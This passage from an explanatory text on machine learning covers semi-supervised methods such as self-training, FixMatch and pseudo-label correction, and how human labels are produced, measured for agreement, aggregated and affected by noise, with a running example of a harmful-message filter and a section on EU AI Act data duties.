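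Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and compared how often each word's images showed women with how strongly a model associated the word with women. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in a CLIP model trained on the collection, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in the image generator Stable Diffusion. These correlations are consistent with the idea that models copy the associations in their data, but the researchers did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether the bias changed. Stable Diffusion's training images also came from a larger, related collection. The results on ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people.

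Unlabelled data can also make a model less useful to some people than to others. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on DINOv2's successor, reports that in a fairness test the model performed 23% worse on images from the lowest-income group than on those from the highest-income group. A likely reason is that web images show poorer homes less often. If so, training on more web images chosen in the same way would leave much of the gap.

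## Learning from a few labels and much unlabelled data

Suppose the company has 200 labelled messages and 9,800 unlabelled ones. The labels give it some evidence of the distinction it wants the filter to make, which it lacked when it could only cluster. Semi-supervised methods extend that evidence to the unlabelled messages, but if their assumptions fail, the filter can be worse than one trained on the 200 labelled messages alone.

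### When unlabelled data can help

Unlabelled messages alone can't separate harmful from harmless, so every method has to assume something about how labels relate to the distribution of messages. Under the smoothness assumption, messages that lie close together usually have the same label, so a typing error shouldn't change a filter's output. The cluster assumption adds that messages form groups and that most messages in a group share a label. The boundary between harmful and harmless should then run through a region that contains few messages. Under the manifold assumption, messages vary in only a few ways, so their embeddings, which may each contain hundreds of numbers, lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Distance along that surface is then a better guide to the label than straight-line distance. For example, two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral are close in a straight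 line but far apart along the curve.

The six messages from the k-means example show how the cluster assumption can fail. The harmful ones were B, which demanded a fake parcel fee, and D, a threat in Spanish. Suppose a labeller marks A harmless and D harmful, and the company applies each label to every message in the same language. Three of the six messages are then mislabelled: B as harmless, and E and F, two innocent messages in Spanish, as harmful. More unlabelled messages would not correct these errors, because they would only make the two languages easier to separate.

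Without any assumption about labels, unlabelled data may do little to reduce the number of labels needed. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál considered a learner that knows the exact distribution of unlabelled examples, which is more than it could learn from any finite sample. They asked how many labels it needs to come within a chosen error of the best rule. For simple rules about a single number, such as "harmful above this score", and a smooth distribution, the extra knowledge reduces the number of labels by at most a constant factor, such as 2. Informally, the learner can convert every score into a percentile, but the right cut-off could still be at any percentile, and only labels can locate it. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for all classes of rules.

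They also found that unlabelled data can mislead even when each label has its own group. In one example, harmless examples have scores around 0, and harmful ones have more widely spread scores around 4. Putting the cut-off at the emptiest point between the groups causes about a quarter more mistakes than the best cut-off, because the harmful scores extend further towards the harmless ones. In another example, the two groups overlap so much that the best cut-off is at the most crowded point.

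These results still leave room for large practical gains. Under a strict version of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues could only limit the saving in labels to a factor of roughly d, the number of dimensions. For an embedding of 500 numbers, the saving could therefore still be very large. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, assumed that the data come from several components and that the best prediction varies smoothly within each. They identified large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning does significantly better than supervised learning. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, challenged the common belief that the saving is marginal without such assumptions. In practice, the company needs labels to check whether the members of each group share a label, and it has few labels.

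### Self-training and consistency training

Self-training is the oldest semi-supervised method. For the message filter, it has four steps:

1. The company trains a model on the 200 labelled messages.
2. The model predicts a label for each of the 9,800 unlabelled messages.
3. The training program keeps every prediction with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.95, and treats it as a pseudo-label.
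4. The company trains the model again on the labels and pseudo-labels together, then returns to step 2.

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which training on a model's confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, can work as well as training on true labels for every example. The confident predictions must be correct, and the model must gradually become more confident about the remaining examples. A high confidence threshold makes the first condition easier to meet but leaves fewer pseudo-labels to learn from.

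Consistency training relies on smoothness instead. The program makes two randomly altered copies of an unlabelled example, runs the model on both and adds a loss for any difference between the predictions. If the model gives one copy of a message probabilities of 0.9 for harmful and 0.1 for harmless, and the other copy 0.6 and 0.4, the squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A model could reduce this loss to zero by giving every message the same prediction, but the ordinary loss on the labelled messages would then be high. As in contrastive learning, the developer has to choose alterations that preserve the answer. Replacing "parcel" with "package" is probably safe, but deleting "not" could turn a reassurance into a threat.

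### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two methods in an image classifier that became a standard point of comparison. For each unlabelled image, the program makes a weakly altered copy, which it may flip or shift by up to an eighth of its width or height, and a heavily distorted one. If the model is confident about the weak copy, its prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the strong copy. For a batch of m unlabelled images, the loss is

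ℓᵤ = (1/m) Σ 1[max qᵢ ≥ τ] · (−ln pᵢ(ŷᵢ))

where qᵢ is the prediction for the weak copy of image i, ŷᵢ is its most probable category, and pᵢ(ŷᵢ) is the probability of that category for the strong copy. The term in square brackets makes the expression 1 if the prediction reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The total loss is ℓₛ + λℓᵤ, where ℓₛ is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled images and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled ones. In most of their experiments, Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, with 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images per batch.

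Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for the weak copy and 0.60 for the strong one. The image adds −ln 0.60, or 0.51, to the sum. If the probability for the weak copy had been 0.80, the image would have added nothing. Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so the labelled images dominate at first, and the unlabelled ones gain influence as the model becomes more confident.

Sohn and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and reran older methods with the same network and code.

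| Method | Error with 250 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training alone (Π-Model) | 54.3% | 14.0% |
| Pseudo-labels alone | 49.8% | 16.1% |
| FixMatch | 5.1% | 4.3% |

With only four labels per category, FixMatch's error averaged 11.4%, but it varied considerably depending on which images were labelled. Some of the improvement comes from the strong distortions, which neither of the simpler methods used. CIFAR-10 also suits the assumptions, because a distorted photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat.

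### Confirmation bias

Suppose 1,000 of the unlabelled messages include 100 harmful ones. The first model correctly labels 60 of these as harmful but labels the other 40 as harmless with high confidence. It labels all 900 harmless messages correctly. Its pseudo-labels are therefore 96% correct overall but 40% wrong on the harmful messages. If the company trains the filter on them, it learns to let those 40 through.

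The mistake persists because retraining on the pseudo-label reinforces it. If the model gives one of the 40 messages a probability of 0.04 of being harmful, its loss against the pseudo-label is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, and the small push from that loss is towards an even lower probability. The true label would have given a loss of about 3.22 and a strong push towards a higher probability. The retrained filter may then match every pseudo-label, which looks like success unless the company compares the filter with labels from people.

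A confidence threshold does not remove these errors, because the model assigns them high confidence. It can even make the imbalance worse. If only 30 of the 60 correct pseudo-labels for harmful messages pass the threshold, but all 40 wrong ones do, the filter then trains on more harmful messages labelled harmless than labelled harmful. Retraining might still correct some of the 40 if they closely resemble messages the model labelled correctly, but this is much less likely if they are all of one kind, such as politely worded fraud.

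In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this overfitting to a model's own wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". They point out that when labels are scarce, the unlabelled examples dominate the loss. In the company's data, unlabelled examples outnumber labelled ones by 49 to 1. The researchers first trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a simple pseudo-labelling method, and got an error of 11.4%. They then added mixup, which blends two images and their labels, so the correct answer might be 70% cat and 30% dog. This discourages extreme confidence, and the error fell to 7.2%.

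With 500 labels, however, the error was 32.1% even with mixup. Only about one image in each batch of 100 was labelled, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of labelled images per batch to correct the model regularly. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer. In its experiments, extra pseudo-labels, such as those from clustering, helped most early in training, when the model's own pseudo-labels were least accurate.

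### Results with pretrained models

Researchers often developed these methods under conditions that a company with 200 labels would not have. For example, Arazo and colleagues studied their settings on 5,000 labelled images while training on as few as 500. A company with 5,000 more labels would do better to train on most of them. Oliver and colleagues raised such problems in a 2018 audit of how researchers evaluated semi-supervised learning. Choosing settings on a large labelled set, or on the test set itself, makes a method look better than it would in use.

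Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing settings with seven measures that need only unlabelled images. They compared semi-supervised methods with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, starting from two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used six datasets, each with two quantities of labels, which gave 12 test cases. The table shows average accuracy with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged.

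| Training method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| SoftMatch, which weights pseudo-labels by confidence | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| Self-training on the model's own pseudo-labels | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Self-training on pseudo-labels from four models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

On average, FixMatch therefore did worse than training that ignored the unlabelled images, and with DINOv2 all four of the existing semi-supervised methods tested did too. Zhang and colleagues compare this with what Oliver and colleagues observed seven years earlier. A pretrained model has already learned much from unlabelled images, so another large unlabelled collection adds less, and wrong pseudo-labels can damage the representations the model already has.

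Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With two labels per category on satellite images, all four existing methods beat training on the labels alone, with either starting model, and SoftMatch raised DINOv2's accuracy from 63.1% to 79.5%. On a task about depth in driving scenes, all four did worse than training on the labels alone, and with five labels per category FixMatch reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8%. This may be because the assumptions behind these methods fit the satellite task better. Satellite images of the same kind of place tend to look alike, but two similar street scenes can have different depths.

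The most successful method in the table, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, and the four resulting models vote on each unlabelled image. It uses no threshold. If three models vote "forest" and one votes "meadow", the pseudo-label is 75% forest and 25% meadow. They count votes instead of averaging probabilities because some models are consistently more confident than others and would dominate the average. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes, but if all four make the same mistake, the pseudo-label used in training gives 100% to the wrong class. The comparison favours this method somewhat, since each of the others started from only one pretrained model.

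### Deciding which pseudo-labels to trust

Newer methods try to get more from pseudo-labels without introducing more errors. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a threshold discards many examples near the boundary between categories, where a classifier has most to learn. They train a small additional network to propose a corrected pseudo-label for each discarded example and to score how useful it would be. This network is trained by trying out an update with the corrected pseudo-labels and measuring the effect on trusted data. They added the method to five existing ones in six settings, and the average error fell in all 30 combinations, by 1.49 percentage points overall. Many of the individual improvements are smaller than the variation between training runs, but improvement in all 30 combinations is unlikely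 to be chance.

Correcting the pseudo-labels matters more than selecting the examples. When Jiang and colleagues chose useful examples but left the original pseudo-labels unchanged, the results were worse than when they rescued no examples. The method would not help with the 40 missed messages. It changes only discarded pseudo-labels, and its trusted data include the model's confident predictions, so it would treat those 40 mistakes as correct.

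*DualFete* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses real labels to evaluate the pseudo-labels. A teacher model labels each small volume of a medical scan, and a student model learns from those labels. If the student's loss on labelled scans falls after a trial update on the pseudo-labels, training makes the teacher more likely to give those pseudo-labels again. If the loss rises, training makes the teacher less likely to do so. This gives the teacher a source of correction outside its own predictions, but the feedback covers only the kinds of error that appear in the labelled scans.

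A developer can also measure how reliable the confident pseudo-labels are before choosing a threshold. In *CW-BASS v2*, Tarubinga (2026) studied models that label every pixel of an image. With a DINOv2 teacher on one dataset, 98% of pixels had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 53% for an older kind of network. An adaptive threshold, which changes with the teacher's confidence, then accepted nearly every pixel. Even with a minimum value that prevented this, the adaptive threshold scored 82.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, while a strict threshold scored 87.4.

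On another dataset, the confident pseudo-labels appeared 98.4% correct when Tarubinga checked them on training images, but only 89.3% correct on held-out images. He therefore proposes using held-out labels to choose between the strict threshold and the adaptive one with its lower limit. The developer uses the strict threshold if the confident pseudo-labels are at least as accurate as it requires, and the adaptive one otherwise. The evidence for the adaptive choice is weak because it comes from a 1.5-point gain in a single training run.

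Even a held-out check can miss the problem with the message filter. If the model is confident about all 1,000 messages, 96% of its pseudo-labels are correct, so they pass a check that requires 95% accuracy. Checking each kind of pseudo-label separately doesn't help, because all the "harmful" ones and 95.7% of the "harmless" ones are correct. To find the failure, the company would have to take the messages that labellers marked harmful and count how many the model missed.

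### Unequal gains and how to correct them

The same problem can affect groups of people. If the first model works well for English speakers but poorly for Spanish speakers, its pseudo-labels will also be worse for Spanish speakers. Training on the unlabelled data may then improve the filter for English speakers and make it worse for Spanish speakers.

*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a simulation with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. The teacher was as accurate as possible for 80% of the data but did not represent the pattern in the rest. Ordinary training on its pseudo-labels worked well for the larger group, but for the smaller group it did worse than training on the 20 labels alone. The researchers also trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs, using a teacher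 that had seen about 800 faces aged over 30 and, in the most extreme case, only 10 younger ones. Ordinary semi-supervised training again did worse than using only the labels. Because the researchers designed these teachers to fail on one group, the experiments show how unlabelled data can do harm but not how often this happens.

Their remedy adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique from 2023. The teacher labels both the unlabelled examples and the examples that people have already labelled. Training then minimises

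L(labels) + λ [L(pseudo-labels, unlabelled examples) − L(pseudo-labels, labelled examples)]

The same arithmetic can estimate a single percentage, such as the share of all messages that are harmful. Suppose labellers marked 9% of the labelled messages harmful, and the teacher marks 5% of the same messages and 6% of the unlabelled ones. With λ at 1, the estimate is 9 + (6 − 5) = 10%. The teacher marks too few messages in both sets, so most of its error cancels in the subtraction. If both sets come from the same source, the teacher's two percentages are equal on average, so the teacher adds no bias, however inaccurate it is.

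An inaccurate teacher can still add random variation, which λ controls. Shoham and colleagues derive a best value of

λ = σ² / [(1 + r)(σ² + σₑ²)]

where r is the ratio of labelled to unlabelled examples, σ² is a limit on how much the gradient varies between labelled examples, and σₑ² is a similar limit for the difference that the teacher's mistakes make to the gradient. With 200 labelled and 9,800 unlabelled messages, a perfect teacher gives a λ of 0.98. If σₑ² equals σ², λ is 0.49, and for a very poor teacher it approaches zero, which leaves ordinary training on the labels. Developers don't know these quantities in advance, so the program adjusts λ during training. In the simulation, the corrected method tended to have the lowest error for the group that the teacher handled badly, especially when the teacher's bias was large. It also did better than labels alone on the age task, even with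 a fairly weak teacher.

To apply the correction, a company with 200 labels has to split them between training the teacher and measuring its mistakes, because it should not use the same messages for both. If it set aside 100 messages for measurement and a tenth were harmful, it would have about 10 harmful messages from which to estimate what the teacher misses. The bias also returns if the labelled messages come from a different source than the unlabelled ones, for example if labellers see only messages that users have reported. The correction also passes on any mistakes the labellers made, because it measures the teacher's errors against their answers.

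## How people produce labels, and why they disagree

The supervised and semi-supervised methods described so far take the labellers' answers as their standard. But a stored label also depends on how someone wrote the instructions, recruited the labellers and designed the labelling interface, and on how a program combined several people's answers into one value.

### From written instructions to a stored value

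The company with the message filter must first define "harmful". In its draft instructions, it might ask labellers to mark any message that threatens, defrauds or harasses the recipient. That leaves open whether a threat has to be serious and whether an exaggerated advert counts as fraud. The company can find such gaps by having a few people label the same small batch and comparing their answers, then add rules where they differ. Each new rule is a policy decision that labellers will apply to thousands of messages.

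Technology companies often hire labellers through contractors. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP article, describes a woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, offers specialists in subjects such as biology $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that lawyers, programmers and investment bankers can earn $150 an hour or more. The choice of labellers limits what the labels can capture, because a person who doesn't know how a bank words its messages may not recognise a fake one.

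The design of the labelling screen also affects the labels. If the screen hides the earlier conversation, a joke between flatmates can look like a threat. If it offers only "harmful" and "harmless", an unsure labeller has to guess, and the database stores the guess in the same form as a confident answer. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four labellers an "I don't know" option for 500 items. The labellers chose it 331 times and gave 1,933 ordinary answers.

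Because individuals make mistakes, the company may ask several people to label each message, then store the majority answer. If every labeller is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right about 90% of the time with three labellers and 94% with five.

### Cohen's kappa

The company can check whether two labellers apply the instructions in the same way by giving them the same messages. Suppose Ana and Ben both label the same 200 messages.

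| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: harmless | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 messages, or 90%. That sounds high, but most messages are harmless, so two people would often agree even if they ignored the content. If each marked a random 15% as harmful, both would choose "harmful" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of messages and "harmless" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which gives 74.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers filled:

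κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If Ana and Ben had each marked half the messages harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so a company should be careful when it compares kappas from different datasets. For more than two labellers, researchers often use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

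Kappa measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose the ten messages that only Ana marked harmful are politely worded fraud. If a supervisor persuades her to mark them harmless, as Ben did, agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.77, but Ana and Ben are now both wrong about those ten messages.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives every labeller the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each labeller's reliability and the correct labels together, without needing any known answers. It assumes that every message has one correct label, that each labeller has fixed error rates, and that labellers make their mistakes independently of one another. For the filter, it works as follows:

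1. For each message, the program takes the share of labellers who marked it harmful as a first estimate of the probability that it is harmful.
2. Using these probabilities as weights, it estimates the overall share of harmful messages. It also estimates how often each labeller answers "harmful" when a message is harmful and when it is harmless.
3. It uses those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each message is harmful.
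4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives a harmful share of 20%. Ana marks 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones as harmful, while Ben and a third labeller, Cleo, each mark 60% and 20%. Only Ana marks a certain message harmful. The initial odds that it is harmful are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Ana's answer multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the other two answers each multiply them by 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. The final odds are 1.125, or a 53% probability that the message is harmful, so Ana's answer narrowly outweighs the other two because she is more reliable.

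The method fails when labellers share a mistake. For example, a set of 100 messages might contain 60 that are harmless, 20 that are obviously harmful and 20 that are politely worded fraud. Ana labels them all correctly. Ben and Cleo both misread the instructions and label the polite fraud harmless, but they get everything else right. The program starts by giving each polite fraud message a one-in-three chance of being harmful. This falls to 11% after one round and 1% after two, then approaches zero. The program ends up rating Ben and Cleo as perfect and Ana as someone who wrongly flags a quarter of harmless messages.

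This happens because the program assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. Two labellers who each independently missed half the harmful messages would often disagree. Ben and Cleo never do, so under this assumption the best explanation is that both are right. Hiring more people who misread the instructions in the same way would strengthen that conclusion. To correct this, the company would need some messages whose correct labels it knows from another source, such as a bank that has confirmed the fraud, and those messages would have to include the polite kind.

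### A label as a measurement

Dawid and Skene's method attributes mistakes to labellers, but some messages are hard for everyone, and a careful labeller can have a bad afternoon. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these causes with a model from psychology and survey research, where a person's answer is treated as an imperfect measurement. For labeller i, item j and occasion t, they write

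Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here Y is the recorded label, μ the true value, β the item's difficulty, ρ the labeller's stable tendency and σ the momentary error. The paper's examples involve people checking factual claims. Item difficulty may make two checkers both struggle with an ambiguous claim that "a recent study" proves coffee cures depression. A stable tendency may lead a checker without medical knowledge to repeatedly reject a true claim about vitamin D. A momentary error may make a checker press the wrong button once, despite knowing that Venus is closer than Earth to the Sun.

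Categories such as "harmful" can't be added up, so the sum is instead a score, which a function converts into the probability of a correct label. With the same function as in the one-layer filter, a score of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%. Suppose a harmful message starts with that score but is hard to interpret (−1.5), and the labeller tends to give senders the benefit of the doubt (−0.5) and is tired (−0.5). The score falls to −0.3 and the probability to 43%.

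Chew and colleagues suggest different remedies for each cause: clearer instructions and trial runs for difficult items, screening and practice rounds for labellers' tendencies, and shorter sessions and a random order of items for momentary error. Telling a stable tendency from a momentary error, however, requires having the same person label the same item more than once. Even then, true value and difficulty are both properties of the item, so if every labeller makes the same mistake, the labels alone cannot show whether the item was hard or the answer was right.

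In a variant of the model, truth can differ between people. The true value becomes

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the interpretation that people share and δᵢⱼ is labeller i's lasting departure from it on item j. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, and neither is mistaken. Labellers can still be wrong by their own standards. If two people both regard sarcasm as offensive but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss", that person's labels contain errors.

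### The test on the VariErr data

To tell a difference of opinion from a mistake, researchers need some evidence of what labellers think on reflection. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected it for natural language inference, in which a person decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three of their four labellers were master's students in computational linguistics, and the fourth was the paper's first author. Each labeller wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they gave. At least a month later, each of them judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

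In one item, a text says that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Four labellers had to decide whether the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5 follows from the text, contradicts it, or does neither. One answered that it follows, but later rejected that answer. Two answered that it does neither, because the text gives no maximum, and kept that answer. The fourth answered that it contradicts the text and later withdrew that answer, although two of the others found the fourth labeller's explanation reasonable.

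By this definition, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers removed answers rejected by the labellers who gave them. It was 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only answers that most of the other labellers accepted. This last increase is partly automatic, since removing answers that other labellers reject leaves fewer disagreements. But even the most filtered data had an average of 1.28 accepted labels per item, so error does not explain all the disagreement. The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary data, because the items came from a collection that researchers had chosen for disagreement.

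Chew and colleagues analysed these data in three ways. In the first analysis, they counted a label as wrong if it differed from the best-supported label. In the second, they counted it as wrong if the labeller later rejected it. In the third, they examined which judges accepted whose answers. The table gives the standard deviation they attributed to each source of variation, with larger numbers meaning more influence.

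| Source of variation | Departure from the best-supported label | Labeller rejects own answer | Judge accepts an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Labeller | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Scoring method | 0.22 | not estimated | not estimated |
| Judge | not estimated | not estimated | 1.08 |
| Particular pair of labeller and judge | not estimated | not estimated | 0.48 |

They conclude that the task fits personal truths better than a single shared one, but the evidence is mixed. Their reasons are that differences between people remain large and that some pairs consistently understand each other better than others. By their own criterion, however, a task with personal truths should show far more variation between labellers and between pairs than between items, and in the last column the items vary more than either. The largest figure in that column is for judges, which suggests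 that some were stricter than others. Strictness could also explain the large labeller figure in the middle column, because people who review answers harshly will reject more of their own.

Their estimate of momentary error is also weak, because nobody labelled the items twice. Instead, the researchers scored each label once on its own and once taking the explanation into account, and treated the two scores as two occasions, so the 0.22 may reflect the scoring rules rather than tiredness or distraction. They also report that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error in the first analysis. But an item counted as ambiguous if the labellers' judgements supported more than one label, so anyone who chose an acceptable second answer was automatically counted as wrong. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training,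 and that four labellers and one task are a narrow basis for conclusions. Although the data don't establish which notion of truth is right, they do show that disagreement has several sources.

### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as error and tried to average it out, by majority vote or by a method such as Dawid and Skene's. Some discard the examples that divide labellers. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that this assumes a single correct answer when there may not be one. She defines human label variation as plausible differences between labels, which can come from ambiguity, uncertainty, real disagreement or several correct options, but not from mistakes such as slips of attention. People can reasonably differ about whether a comment is toxic, for example, though nearly everyone agrees on whether a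 photograph contains a bird. Plank cites a study of sentence inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and she warns that training only on examples with high agreement can make a model worse.

A developer can keep the variation by training on the distribution of votes, as Singh and colleagues did, or by predicting each labeller's answer. Models that predict each answer typically use one shared network to process the message, with a small separate output for each labeller. The filter could then predict that eight of its ten labellers would call a message harmful, and identify which eight. This approach needs many labels from each person, and it gives little information about how people who never labelled anything would answer.

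Plank's theoretical case for preserving variation is stronger than the empirical evidence. She acknowledges that there is little evidence for training directly on separate labels in language tasks. She also points out that most papers proposing such methods still test them against a single correct answer, so a model gets no credit for representing disagreement well.

Averaging labels suits questions whose answers can be checked independently, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, though it won't remove a prejudice the labelers share, such as one against a dialect. Keeping the full distribution of labels suits questions about how people react, because a majority vote can hide the reactions of the people a filter is supposed to protect. For example, a majority vote would label a message "harmless" even if 30% of recipients would feel threatened by it.

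Many tasks contain both kinds of question. Whether a message about an unpaid debt is fraudulent is a matter of fact, but whether its tone amounts to harassment depends on the reader. The company would do better to ask these separately than to combine them in one "harmful" label. Even if it keeps the variation in the answers, someone still has to choose what share of objections is enough to block a message, because the filter must either block it or let it through.

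### Time limits, unclear instructions and missing skills

Careless or unqualified work can also look like a difference of opinion, so working conditions affect how much of the disagreement is worth keeping. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. More than half of those given an estimated time for their tasks felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and the report also lists unclear evaluation criteria as a problem for workers. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid while they waited for tasks.

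These are workers' own accounts, collected by organisations that campaign for better conditions, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer. They are good evidence that workers do rushed and unfamiliar work, but they don't measure how many labels are wrong as a result. AFP's interviews don't measure this either. A Kenyan labeller described days spent outlining wounds in photographs of dead people without mental health support, and shifts of up to 20 hours. Scale AI's reply gave no accuracy figures, but said that the company warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop when they choose and pays at least the local minimum hourly wage.

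The VariErr labellers had relevant training and spent about 26 hours each on 500 items, or roughly three minutes per item, yet they later rejected 11% of their own explanations. Time and skill therefore don't eliminate inconsistency. There was no second group working under pressure, so we can't tell from this figure how much inconsistency a time limit would add. A company could measure this fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen labellers different time limits on messages with known answers.

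### Labellers who use language models

Labellers who are paid by the task have a reason to let a language model do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text. The sample was small and came from one platform, and language models have improved greatly since. The share may be lower when people only choose between two buttons, because a model saves the most time on tasks like summarising. Model use is also harder to detect there, because a click leaves no text to examine.

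If Ben and Cleo both paste messages into the same model, the company pays for two opinions and gets one. When the model is wrong, both labels are wrong, as in the polite fraud example. Their kappa will still be high, and the Dawid–Skene algorithm will rate them above Ana, who reads the messages herself. If the company later used these labels to test a filter built on the same model, the test would no longer be an independent check.

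### What EU law requires

Label quality is becoming a legal duty for some systems. *Article 10* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems developed by training models on data, and it requires their providers to manage the training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes how they label, clean and aggregate the data. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

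The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article sets no minimum for the number of labellers or how much they must agree, and no standard for their working conditions. The requirement that data be free of errors is clearest where a correct answer exists. For disputed judgements, the duty to state what a label measures is probably more useful, because the provider must then decide whether "toxic" means toxic to most people or to those the comment is about.

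The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but kept these duties. It moved the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. A provider may use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, and must delete them afterwards. These data can help show whether labellers treat groups differently. The European Commission can also limit the requirements of Article 10 for AI in certain regulated products where product law gives equivalent protection.

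The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Filtering private messages is not on that list, so the company with the filter would probably have no duties under Article 10, but a developer whose program ranks job applicants will have those duties from December 2027.

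## What mistaken labels do during training

Even a careful company will train on some wrong labels. The harm they do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Correct labels usually outweigh scattered mistakes, but the model learns a mistake that labellers keep making.

### Random, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three models of label noise. Under random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as when labellers misclick. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the correct label. For example, labellers who hesitate to accuse anyone may miss 40% of harmful messages but never mark a harmless one as harmful. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the message, so labellers might catch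 every open threat but miss most politely worded fraud.

A transition matrix T records these chances. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example whose correct label is i receives the recorded label j. The hesitant labellers have this matrix:

| Correct label | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

With two categories, if 20% of all labels flip at random, the matrix has 0.8 in both entries for correct labels and 0.2 in both entries for wrong ones. With more categories, the matrix also shows which ones people confuse. For example, Cheng and colleagues expect people to label a dog as a cat more often than as a boat. When noise is instance-dependent, the chance of a wrong label varies with the example, so each example x needs its own matrix, T(x).

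### How noise changes the filter's decisions

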